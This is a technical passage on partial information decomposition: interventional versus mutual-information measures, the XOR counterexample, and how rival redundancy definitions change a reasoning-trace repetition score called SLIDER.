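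Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that a causal decomposition has to use interventions, because a joint distribution alone does not determine causal effects. Jansma measures a source's effect as the largest change in the expected outcome that setting the source can produce. The redundant part for two sources is the smaller of their separate effects, and the synergistic part is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the redundant and unique parts.

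A researcher could apply this to sentences by treating each as present or absent. Suppose each of two sentences is present with probability p when nobody intervenes on it.

| Rule | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| either sentence is enough | 1 − p | p |
| both sentences are needed | p | 1 − p |

In the full trace, p is 1. Two copies of a sentence then have purely synergistic causal power, because only removing both changes the outcome. Two jointly needed sentences have purely redundant causal power, because removing either one changes it. Mutual information gives the opposite labels. In the full trace, the decomposition requires only the effects of removing each sentence alone and both together, so it adds no evidence beyond group ablation.

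### More than two sources

Treating the past as one block keeps the number of sources at two. If each past sentence were a separate source, the decomposition would quickly become impractical, because it has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. For eight sources it has more than 5 × 10²², according to Williams and Beer.

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that the definition SLIDER uses cannot extend to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme without negative parts. In the standard counterexample, two steps state independent bits, a third states their XOR, and the target consists of all three bits. Any two steps determine the third, so the total information is 2 bits. Each step provides 1 bit that neither of the others provides alone but that the other two provide together. The scheme counts these three overlaps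 as separate parts, which add up to 3 bits, so some other part has to be negative.

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) presents a similar result for three sources as a reason to drop the requirement that the parts add up to the whole. According to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026), the proof of that result also implicitly assumes that no part is negative. Allowing negative parts would therefore be another way to avoid the result, but a negative amount of shared information between sentences is hard to interpret.

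### Disagreement between definitions

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. The approaches disagree even on a simple example with two sources. In this example, the answer is a point with two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One step finds the first coordinate and another finds the second.

For each possible answer, Williams and Beer's measure takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then averages these amounts. Each step narrows four equally likely points to two, which gives 1 bit of information whatever the answer is, so the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) objected to this measure in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. Liardi and colleagues explain that it compares the amount of information rather than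 its content. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, there is no redundancy here, and each step provides 1 bit of unique information.

Liardi and colleagues also report a defence of assigning some redundancy to this case. If we rename the four points A, B, C and D, the probabilities stay the same, but the answer no longer has visible coordinates. Each step then rules out two of the four outcomes, and both steps can rule out the same one. If the point is (1, 1), both rule out (0, 0). A measure that depends only on probabilities has no basis for treating the coordinates as separate subjects. This is a fair mathematical point, but someone looking for repetition in a trace cares what the steps are about, and the second coordinate does not repeat the first.

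The choice can change SLIDER's result. Suppose the answer consists of three independent bits, the past contains the first and second, and the current step contains the first and third.

| Definition | Redundant | Unique to the current step | Synergistic | Step-RRI (η = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Williams and Beer's measure counts the step as repetitive, although the third bit appears nowhere else. In this case, the definition that Halder and colleagues chose gives the more sensible result that the step is not repetitive. Liardi and colleagues find that this definition also satisfies more of the proposed mathematical properties than any other.
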